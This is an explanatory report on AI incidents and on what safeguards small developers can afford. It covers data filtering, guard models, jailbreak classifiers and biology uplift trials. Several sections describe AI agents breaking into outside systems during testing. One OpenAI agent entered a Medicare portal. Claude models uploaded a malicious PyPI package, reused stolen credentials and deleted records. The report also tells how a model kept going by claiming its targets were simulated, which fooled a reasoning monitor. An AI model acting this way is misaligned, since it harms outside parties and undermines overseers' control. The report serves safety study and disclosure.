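The search that followed the Hugging Face attack uncovered an earlier break-in. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. The agent reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

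OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days after it happened. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI did not know what had happened. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but took at least another 29 days to send an email. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

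The delay mattered because the portal had a vulnerability that anyone else who found it could have used too. The agency's security team confirmed the flaw on 15 September. It seems to have stayed open for almost three months, and OpenAI knew about it for at least one of them. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

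OpenAI had informed Hugging Face much faster, within two days of its own alert. Hugging Face already knew about the attack and had announced it, so silence would have achieved little. The Australian agency did not know anything was wrong, so an early warning was more valuable but also easier to put off. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

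### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which require them to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the exercises online.

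A fourth case emerged in August, while Anthropic was collecting records to give METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after it was unable to abort its task.

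Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September. At first it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Further experiments cast doubt on this. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. It acknowledged that its earlier claims about what Claude believed were too strong.

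Anthropic has notified everyone affected, added tests based on these incidents and set stricter requirements for outside firms that run unreleased models. But in a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Another new system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

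Anthropic did not discover every incident involving its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on real systems after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### A small company with millions of young users

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including cartoon figures, celebrities and self-described therapists. Kentucky's attorney general put its audience at more than 20 million monthly users, a figure from a third-party statistics site. Its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, less than OpenAI now takes in every hour, while its computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. These financial figures come from the chief executive's court declaration, which the news site 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny's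 *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relayed. To save money, the company stopped building models from scratch and began retraining open-weight ones.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). A wrongful death lawsuit that year led several states to investigate the company. They found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide.

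Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026. The state alleges that the company marketed its product as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. Neither the state's allegations nor the families' cases, which were settled without a trial, establish what the chatbots caused.

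Character.AI voluntarily restricted what minors could do on its platform. But it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Lawsuits were probably not the main cause. The company itself said the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

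Character.AI's bankruptcy put both its safeguards and its users' private conversations at risk. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale of its assets, warning that a buyer could reverse the restrictions on minors because no law or court order required them. The sale was to include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Oregon secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of users' data, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement from the state's justice department.

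On 2 December, the company named a winning bidder for the platform, at a little over $32 million, and said the new owner would uphold its safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The people who made that promise may no longer be in charge if the new owner breaks it. Frontier labs can also abandon safeguards, but they are less likely to be sold at auction a few months after introducing them.

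Size does not explain all of this. Companion chatbots hold long, emotional conversations with the public, including children, and large companies that sell to consumers face similar dangers. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had also encouraged self-harm, but OpenAI had enough money to keep operating and to pay for lawyers if anyone sued. Small developers that sell to businesses, such as Writer, have much less contact with vulnerable users.

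### Replika, Chai and DeepSeek

Other small developers of companion apps have changed their products after outsiders raised concerns. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because Luka had no effective way to keep children out. A regulator can impose such a fine without proving that a chatbot injured anyone, so a small developer can face a privacy fine sooner than a lawsuit over a death.

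Also in 2023, a Belgian man died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. Chai's developer had built the model by retraining GPT-J, an open-weight model from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Chai added a message directing users to help, but journalists at Vice found that the chatbot still gave dangerous answers about suicide. EleutherAI could not see or stop those conversations.

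DeepSeek's best-known security lapse was an exposed database. In January 2025, as its chatbot was becoming popular around the world, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open the database, which held more than a million lines of records, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek closed it within an hour of hearing from Wiz, but that quick response is little evidence of how long it had been open or who else had found it. The mistake had nothing to do with how the model behaved, and a developer of any size could have avoided it by requiring a password.

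### Abuse images made with downloaded models

Sexual deepfakes are harder to trace to a developer. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Someone downloads a model, retrains it on abusive or sexual material, and uses it privately or shares it without the original developer knowing. The sparse documentation of image models suggests that few of their developers have reported much that would make this retraining harder.

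Responsibility can also be hard to assign because, as Casper and colleagues point out, open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries. For example, one company may train a model, a hobbyist may modify it, and another person may use it to build a website that turns photographs of clothed people into nudes. A police report or news story might name the website and never mention the model. The incident would then be missing from the original developer's record, although its model had made the abuse easier.

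### Why counting incidents misleads

Any count of incidents by developer omits misuse that nobody can trace. It can also reflect how popular a developer's products are. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms linked to AI, names OpenAI as the alleged developer and deployer of the system involved in a data breach at a government agency in the Australian state of New South Wales. The agency disclosed in October 2025 that the breach might have affected up to 3,000 people. The security news site teiss reported that the breach came from a former contractor's use of an AI platform. The contractor could have made the same mistake with almost any chatbot, so the case would count toward OpenAI's total mainly because ChatGPT is popular.

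News coverage adds to the bias. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that collects cases automatically from news outlets, and journalists are more likely to write about OpenAI than about a company their readers have never heard of. Business customers may also settle a problem privately, so a developer like AI21 Labs could have incidents that no reporter hears about.

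The number of users can greatly affect how incident counts compare. In an invented example, Firm A has 400 million users and 60 recorded incidents, while Firm B has 2 million users and six, so Firm B has 20 times as many incidents per user.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 million | 2 million |
| Recorded incidents | 60 | 6 |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 0.15 | 3 |
| Assumed share of incidents that become public | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
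| Estimated incidents per million users | 0.3 | 30 |

Firm A has ten times as many recorded incidents as Firm B, but Firm B has 20 times as many per user. If a larger share of Firm A's incidents become public because it has better monitoring and attracts more press attention, the real per-user difference could be a hundredfold.

Dividing by users doesn't always make the comparison fair. People may spend hours a day with a companion chatbot and only a few minutes a week with a writing assistant, so incidents per hour of use could give a different ranking. For downloaded models, nobody knows the number of users. Break-ins during internal tests have little to do with the number of customers, so it is better to divide them by the number of test runs. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Without the same figure from other developers,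 we can't tell whether Anthropic's tests were unusually dangerous. Incident counts also ignore severity, since a death and a leaked spreadsheet each count as one incident.

The record of the Hugging Face attack could easily have lacked a developer's name. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know whether the attacker had used a closed or open-weight model. The public learned the answer because OpenAI had logs of its agents' work and connected them to the attack. If a criminal had instead run a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, Z.ai would have had no logs to search.

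The absence of similar disclosures from Z.ai, Moonshot or Mistral is therefore weak evidence that their agents have stayed inside their test environments. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once, so a near-frontier developer could plausibly have such an incident. Most small developers face less of this risk because their models are not capable enough to chain together several unknown flaws. Their incidents are more likely to involve private data, harmful conversations or abusive images.

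### Noticing, fixing, telling and explaining

A developer's response depends on what it can see and on how quickly it uses what it sees. The documented cases differ in both.

| Incident | Who noticed first | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Disclosed its role two days after its own alert; published a technical report and let outsiders investigate |
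| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Emailed the agency at least 29 days after documenting the breach |
| Claude breaks into outside systems | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | Notified those affected; published its findings and later corrected them |
| Character.AI's chatbots and self-harm | Families | Settled lawsuits and restricted minors' access |
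| Replika's handling of user data | Italian regulator | Changed its privacy and age controls, but still received a fine |
| DeepSeek's open database | Wiz | Closed it within an hour |

The frontier labs' biggest advantage is that they can search old records for incidents. OpenAI searched billions of training and test runs, and Anthropic used Claude to read the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. A small developer could not afford a search on that scale, but it would also have far fewer records to read. It would still have to keep those records and decide to search them. Anthropic, for example, had records of the Opus 4.6 break-in from January but did not find it until August.

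A developer's ability to fix a problem depended more on whether it had published the model's weights than on its size. OpenAI could cut off access to its research model, and Character.AI, with far less money, could restrict what minors did on every account. The makers of GPT-J and the early open-weight image models could not impose such restrictions on copies people had already downloaded.

A company that publishes model weights often has neither a list of the people affected by an incident nor a way to reach them. But the Medicare case shows that a rich company with good records can still be slow to notify people, and an early warning to one government agency would have taken OpenAI almost no effort. A developer's legal duty to send such a warning depends on where it operates and whether the law covers companies of its size.

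Publishing a thorough account takes much more work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation should cover, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the model tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. It spent six days at OpenAI and covered much less. Greenblatt notes that the agreement excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how much damage was done and how well the company responded. METR took no payment, and OpenAI gave it about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their full reasoning. Anthropic has since agreed to an initial eight-week investigation with wider access. A company with 50 employees would struggle to support either investigation while repairing its systems.

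A first account can be much shorter. Hugging Face published one within five days of the intrusion, although it didn't yet know who the attacker was or whether customer data had been affected. Anthropic later withdrew an explanation in its July report, but by publishing the report it told the public about three break-ins weeks before the full analysis was ready. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited until it had a complete account, which left the agency with an unfixed flaw. Small developers can follow Hugging Face's example by saying what they know, what they have fixed and what they are still checking.

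## Which safeguards can a small developer adopt cheaply?

A short public account of an incident takes a developer a few hours of staff time. Some measures that prevent incidents take only slightly more, while others cost a developer with 50 employees about as much as one with 5,000.

Suppose a safeguard has a fixed cost F, which is the same for developers of any size, and a running cost equal to a share v of the developer's budget C. The safeguard's total cost, as a share of the budget, is then F/C + v. The table shows this share for two training budgets, using illustrative figures.

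| Safeguard | Budget of $2 million | Budget of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a running cost of 1% | $20,000 (1%) | $5 million (1%) |
| Test with a fixed cost of $300,000 | 15% | 0.06% |

Both developers can afford the filter, but the test takes up a 250 times larger share of the small developer's budget than of the large developer's. The test would cost Writer about 4% of the $7–8 million it spent building its model.

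A safeguard can be cheap for a small developer because its fixed cost is low, or because someone else has already paid that cost and gives the result away. Large companies have given away guard models, and researchers have given away safety tests. The cost of running a safeguard alongside an online service depends on how many users the service has, so a developer with few users pays little.

### Filtering dangerous text out of the training data

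A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining. If the developer first removes documents about a dangerous subject, such as how to make viruses more harmful, the model may never learn it. An attacker who downloaded the model and trained away its refusals would then get little useful information about that subject.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI and AISI tested this idea by training several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter first searched every document for terms that a larger language model had compiled from biology papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need another look. A small classifier then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain dangerous knowledge. In the strictest version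 of the filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had flagged.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the strictly filtered one 35%. In a harder format, where the model can't compare the options, filtering lowered the score from 36% to 24%, which is about what guessing would produce. The average score on general knowledge fell by only half a percentage point.

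Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining by fine-tuning the model for a few hundred steps or fewer, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge either, although it quickly broke one of the best alternative safeguards. This matters for a small developer whose customers adapt its model to their own work without meaning to make it dangerous.

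Building and running the filter took 0.83% of the computing used to train the model. About 70% of that went on building it, mostly on having a larger model label and write examples for the classifier, so a developer that could reuse a finished filter would need only about 0.25%. The share is higher for smaller models, because filtering compute grows with the amount of text, while training compute grows with both the text and the number of parameters. For a model with one billion parameters and the same training text, the same filter would take nearly 6%.

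Filtering can cost more in dollars than these percentages suggest. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for a day and a half, which comes to about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour, the price used in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). By that paper's conversion rate, training the model would take about 26,000 chip-hours, so filtering used roughly a tenth as much machine time. One likely reason for the higher share is that the word search runs on ordinary processors while the expensive chips sit idle. A developer on a tight budget could run that stage on cheaper machines.

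Filtering has limits that spending more would not remove. The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, as a search tool would. Filtering also seems to work better on detailed knowledge, such as the facts needed to explain a laboratory method, than on behaviour such as insulting someone, which takes very few facts. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well filtering works for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. A small developer worried about hacking therefore has little reason to expect much from it.

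A determined attacker can also restore the removed knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the hard part, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. For protein models, the missing data is easier to find because viral sequences are available in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of such models, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, about $80 of computing restored the lost performance.

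The most important contrary result comes from gpt-oss, for which OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full biology datasets. With both models' refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

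The two results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document that touched the subject, while OpenAI left half of the material in several datasets, which may be plenty for a large model. The OpenAI comparison is also weaker, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models shared a design and differed mainly in their training data. A developer that filters lightly may spend money on the safeguard and get almost no protection, so it should test the model afterwards.

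A newer method, which filters individual words instead of whole documents, may work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) kept each document but stopped the model from learning from the dangerous words in it, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only weakened it to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The experiments needed no more than eight chips at a time, which many university groups can rent. However, the effect was smaller in smaller models, which small developers tend to train.

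At the Swiss university EPFL, Glarou and Jaggi (2026, *DETER*) filtered the training text and also trained the model at intervals to get worse at the unwanted subject. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover its medical knowledge as one trained with filtering alone. Neither method has a track record in commercial models yet.

Research groups and small companies already filter their pretraining data. The data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the data for ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins. But a developer that retrains someone else's model, as Character.AI came to do, cannot filter that model's pretraining data. It can only choose a base model whose developer did so.

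### Matching images against lists of known abuse

Makers of image models can remove known child sexual abuse material from their training data without having anyone look at it. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from images that their analysts have confirmed as abuse. The developer computes a hash for each training image and discards any image whose hash matches one on the list. Some kinds of hash still match if someone resizes or slightly alters the image. Computing a hash takes far less computation than training on the image, so the running cost is small. The fixed cost is mostly for arranging an agreement with an organisation that keeps a list, and for staff time to report matches to the authorities.

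Small developers can filter their training data using child-protection groups' lists of known abuse images. LAION, a small German nonprofit, did this after Stanford researchers found links to such images in its dataset LAION-5B in 2023. The dataset contained links to billions of images, and developers had used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched the lists. Black Forest Labs, another small developer, worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps such a list, to filter data for its FLUX.1 Kontext image model.

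Matching can't find new images, because no analyst has added them to a list. It also doesn't prevent a model from combining what it has learned from legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children. A developer can reduce that danger by also filtering out sexual content, which requires a classifier and will remove some harmless pictures. People can still retrain a downloaded model on abuse images, and many have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shared filters for training data, and for ways to remove a model's ability to make fake nudes so that fine-tuning doesn't restore it. Shared filters would help small developers most, because the whole field would share a fixed cost.

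### Guard models and their false alarms

Small developers can download guard models, which label unsafe requests and answers, for free. Examples are IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. When a guard model labels a request or an answer unsafe, the developer's software can block it, send it for a second check or let it through. Developers can give gpt-oss-safeguard their own written policy, so a small company can change the rules without training a model.

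Most accuracy figures for these models come from papers that introduce a competing guard. The table shows several models' F1 scores for recognising harmful answers, as reported in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) and *RealGuard* (2026). F1 is high only if a guard catches most harmful answers and most of its alarms are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Guard model | Parameters | Average in *HaloGuard 2.0* | Average in *RealGuard* |
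|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | not given | 79.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 83.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 83.6 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 80.9 | not given |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | not given | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | not given | 64.4 |

The two columns use different sets of benchmarks, and the Qwen3Guard figures in *HaloGuard 2.0* come from Alibaba's own team. Even so, the smallest Qwen3Guard does almost as well as one 13 times its size, and much better than either version of Llama Guard, so a small developer loses little by choosing the cheapest model. Small guards are also fast. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) gives a typical response time of about 20 milliseconds for a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard and 63 milliseconds for an eight-billion-parameter version.

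False alarms are the main hidden drawback of guard models. *Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the items in a test of over-flagging. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that Granite Guardian 3.3 wrongly flagged 54.9% of 532 harmless items. Semalith, the rival guard that the paper introduces, flagged 47.4% of the same items, so some of them may be unusually hard or mislabeled.

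Even a much lower false alarm rate causes trouble when few requests are harmful. For example, a hypothetical service might receive a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful. A guard that catches 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others would stop 800 harmful messages and about 50,000 harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless messages would annoy too many customers, and a small developer can't afford to pay people to review the alarms. It would have to make the guard less strict or use it only for the most serious dangers.

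Anthropic had the same problem with the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The new version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. At that refusal rate, the service in the example would turn away about 500 harmless messages a day.

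Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first check is a probe, a simple formula that detects signs of danger in the calculations the main model already makes while writing its answer. It adds almost no computation, so Anthropic can apply it to every conversation. Only suspicious conversations go to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to the second check rather than a refusal.

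A small developer can copy this design, since the method is public and anyone who runs a model can read its internal calculations. It could also use a small free guard for the first stage and a larger one for the second. The testing is harder to copy. Anthropic's red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness. At an assumed $100 an hour, that work would cost $170,000, or 8.5% of a $2 million budget. A small developer that skips this testing can still run the filter cheaply, but it won't know how well the filter withstands attacks.

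Tse and colleagues recommend publishing a guard with a model's weights, even though people who download the model can leave the guard out. The guard can still prevent accidental harm, deter unskilled attackers and give companies that build on the model a starting point for their own filters.

### Public tests

A developer that can't pay to create its own safety tests can run existing ones, such as WMDP-Bio. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests would have cost a developer with a $2 million budget more than 10% of it, but the developer can now use the questions for the price of running its model on them. EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software that runs many standard tests in the same way for every model, and AISI publishes a similar tool called Inspect.

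Free tests can mislead an inexperienced user. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could guess. Training data that contains test questions can also inflate scores. A high score shows that a model knows some relevant biology, but not that it could guide a beginner through laboratory work. These tests are most useful for comparing models. If a model scores no better than older ones that are already free to download, its release probably adds little danger in that field.

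Developers of open-weight models should also test what happens after someone tampers with the weights, which can be cheap for a small model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that each fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50 in computing. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it planned for a far stronger opponent with technical experts and a computing budget of millions of dollars. A $50 attack can show that a safeguard fails against an amateur, but a safeguard that survives it could still fail against an opponent with those resources.

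Universities and companies that adapt an existing model have a particular reason to test its refusals before and after. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless. The developer can catch this by giving the original and adapted models the same few hundred harmful requests and comparing their answers.

### A contact, a licence and a safety card

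The cheapest safeguards are documents, whose costs are low and almost entirely fixed. A contact for reporting flaws needs an email address, a short explanation of what to send and a promise not to sue people who test the model in good faith. Such a contact would have helped when Wiz found DeepSeek's exposed database. The researchers told *Wired* they had sent the warning to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess.

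Outsiders can find flaws that a developer has missed. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking its first classifiers, one participant found a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous questions. A small developer can accept reports without paying rewards, but someone with the authority to act needs to read them promptly. That did not happen with OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal.

An acceptable-use policy costs little to write because a developer can adapt an existing one. The model cards of about a fifth of the most popular open-weight models mention such a policy. However, a separate policy may have no force if the model has a permissive licence, partly because nobody has to accept further terms to use the model. Chae and colleagues add that American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. A developer that wants to forbid certain uses should therefore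 put the restrictions in the licence itself and ask people to accept it before they download the model.

Some small developers and research groups restrict how their models can be used through the licence. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its BLOOM model under a "responsible AI licence" that lists forbidden uses, and published a version that other projects can adopt. Cohere attaches an acceptable-use addendum to a licence that forbids commercial use. These restrictions make a model less open. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude particular fields of use, so some companies and volunteers may avoid the model.

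A licence mainly influences people who have something to lose, such as companies with lawyers and websites that host models. It won't stop an anonymous user who makes abuse images at home. Courts may also decide that copyright doesn't protect model weights, which would weaken any licence based on it. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions often get lost when people modify a model and upload it again. The policy is much easier to enforce on a developer's own service, where the developer can close accounts.

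A structured safety card is a model card with set headings for safety, so that a missing answer is easy to see. Chae and colleagues propose a template that covers where the model came from, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in safety tests. The heading on the model's origin is especially useful for small developers that build on other people's work. A hospital that receives a retrained model needs to know which model it started as, whether it was trained on another model's answers, and whether anyone repeated the safety tests after retraining.

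Filling in such a card takes little time if the developer has done the work it describes. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, report what share of documents each version of their filter removed, how much computing it used and how the resulting models scored. Many companies' model cards omit these details. A card gives customers specific claims to check, and an honest "not tested" is more useful to them than a general warning. But a card can't make a model safer by itself, and a careless developer can fill it with copied text.

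### Costs and effects compared

| Safeguard | Type of cost | Evidence of effect | Does it survive open release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous text | Mostly the fixed cost of building the filter; 0.83% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, of which running it took about 0.25%; a larger share for smaller models | Strong for biology knowledge in experiments; little effect in gpt-oss | Yes, until someone retrains the model on the missing material |
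| Matching known abuse images | Low fixed cost and small running cost | Removes known images from the data; effect on what the model can make is uncertain | Yes, but others can retrain the model on abuse images |
| Free guard model | Running; grows with the number of users | Moderate to good on benchmarks, with many false alarms | Only where the person running the model keeps it |
| Two-stage classifier | About 1% extra computing at Anthropic, plus fixed costs for building and testing | Strong in Anthropic's own tests | No, except on a hosted service |
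| Public tests | Low fixed cost for each model | Good for comparing models; weak proof of safety | Results apply only to the unmodified model |
| Contact for reporting flaws | Low fixed cost, plus staff time | Individual cases | Partly; users must install any fix themselves |
| Acceptable-use policy in the licence | Low fixed cost | Little direct evidence; probably deters companies more than criminals | On paper, though modified copies may drop the terms |
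| Structured safety card | Low fixed cost if the developer has run the tests | Informs users; no direct effect on the model | Yes for the original; modified versions need their own |

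## Which safeguards stay expensive however small the developer is?

Small developers can copy a free guard model, but other safeguards are much harder to share. What an experiment costs depends on how many participants it needs, and what a secure data centre costs depends on how skilled the likely thieves are. Neither costs much less for a developer with fewer employees.

### An eight-week trial that cost $1.9 million

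In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory uplift trial so far, comparing novices with and without AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers chose a low-risk virus that cannot replicate on its own. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use.

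Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and that group got further through most of the procedures. Using results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. There were far fewer successes than they had planned for, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but they can't show whether the models of 2025 helped novices a little or not at all.

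The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post by one of its authors that METR (2026) published. That is 95% of a $2 million training budget but 0.4% of a $500 million one. Testing a weaker model wouldn't be cheaper, because researchers need more participants to detect a smaller effect. The work also needs legal and ethical care. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* mentions an ethics board, a biosafety committee, safety officers who watched the participants, and an advisory board of outside experts.

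METR's post argues that the need for skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and that such trials take too long for commercial release schedules. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The post proposes running trials about twice a year and using faster tests for each release in between. A developer that publishes its weights would still need a trial's result before release, because it could not respond to a worrying result by tightening its safeguards afterward, as the developer of a closed model could.

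### Smaller trials and what they miss

A trial without a laboratory is easier to run, but it answers a different question.

| Trial | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer, for up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate with models as without |
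| Reflection AI | 20 novices | A written laboratory plan, in five hours | Average score of 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from models, while the laboratory trial found no clear one. (The number of participants comes from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published trials.) Getting a written answer right is easier than keeping cells alive, so a computer-based trial may exaggerate the danger. The laboratory trial may understate it, because many participants never learned to use the models well. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

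Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the smallest of the three trials. Reflection AI, a newer developer of open-weight models, isn't small, since it used 10,500 advanced chips for one stage of Beam's training, but its trial is closer to what a small developer could afford. Ten people used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3 to plan how to recreate a historical pandemic virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the K3 users scored zero, and one K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points.

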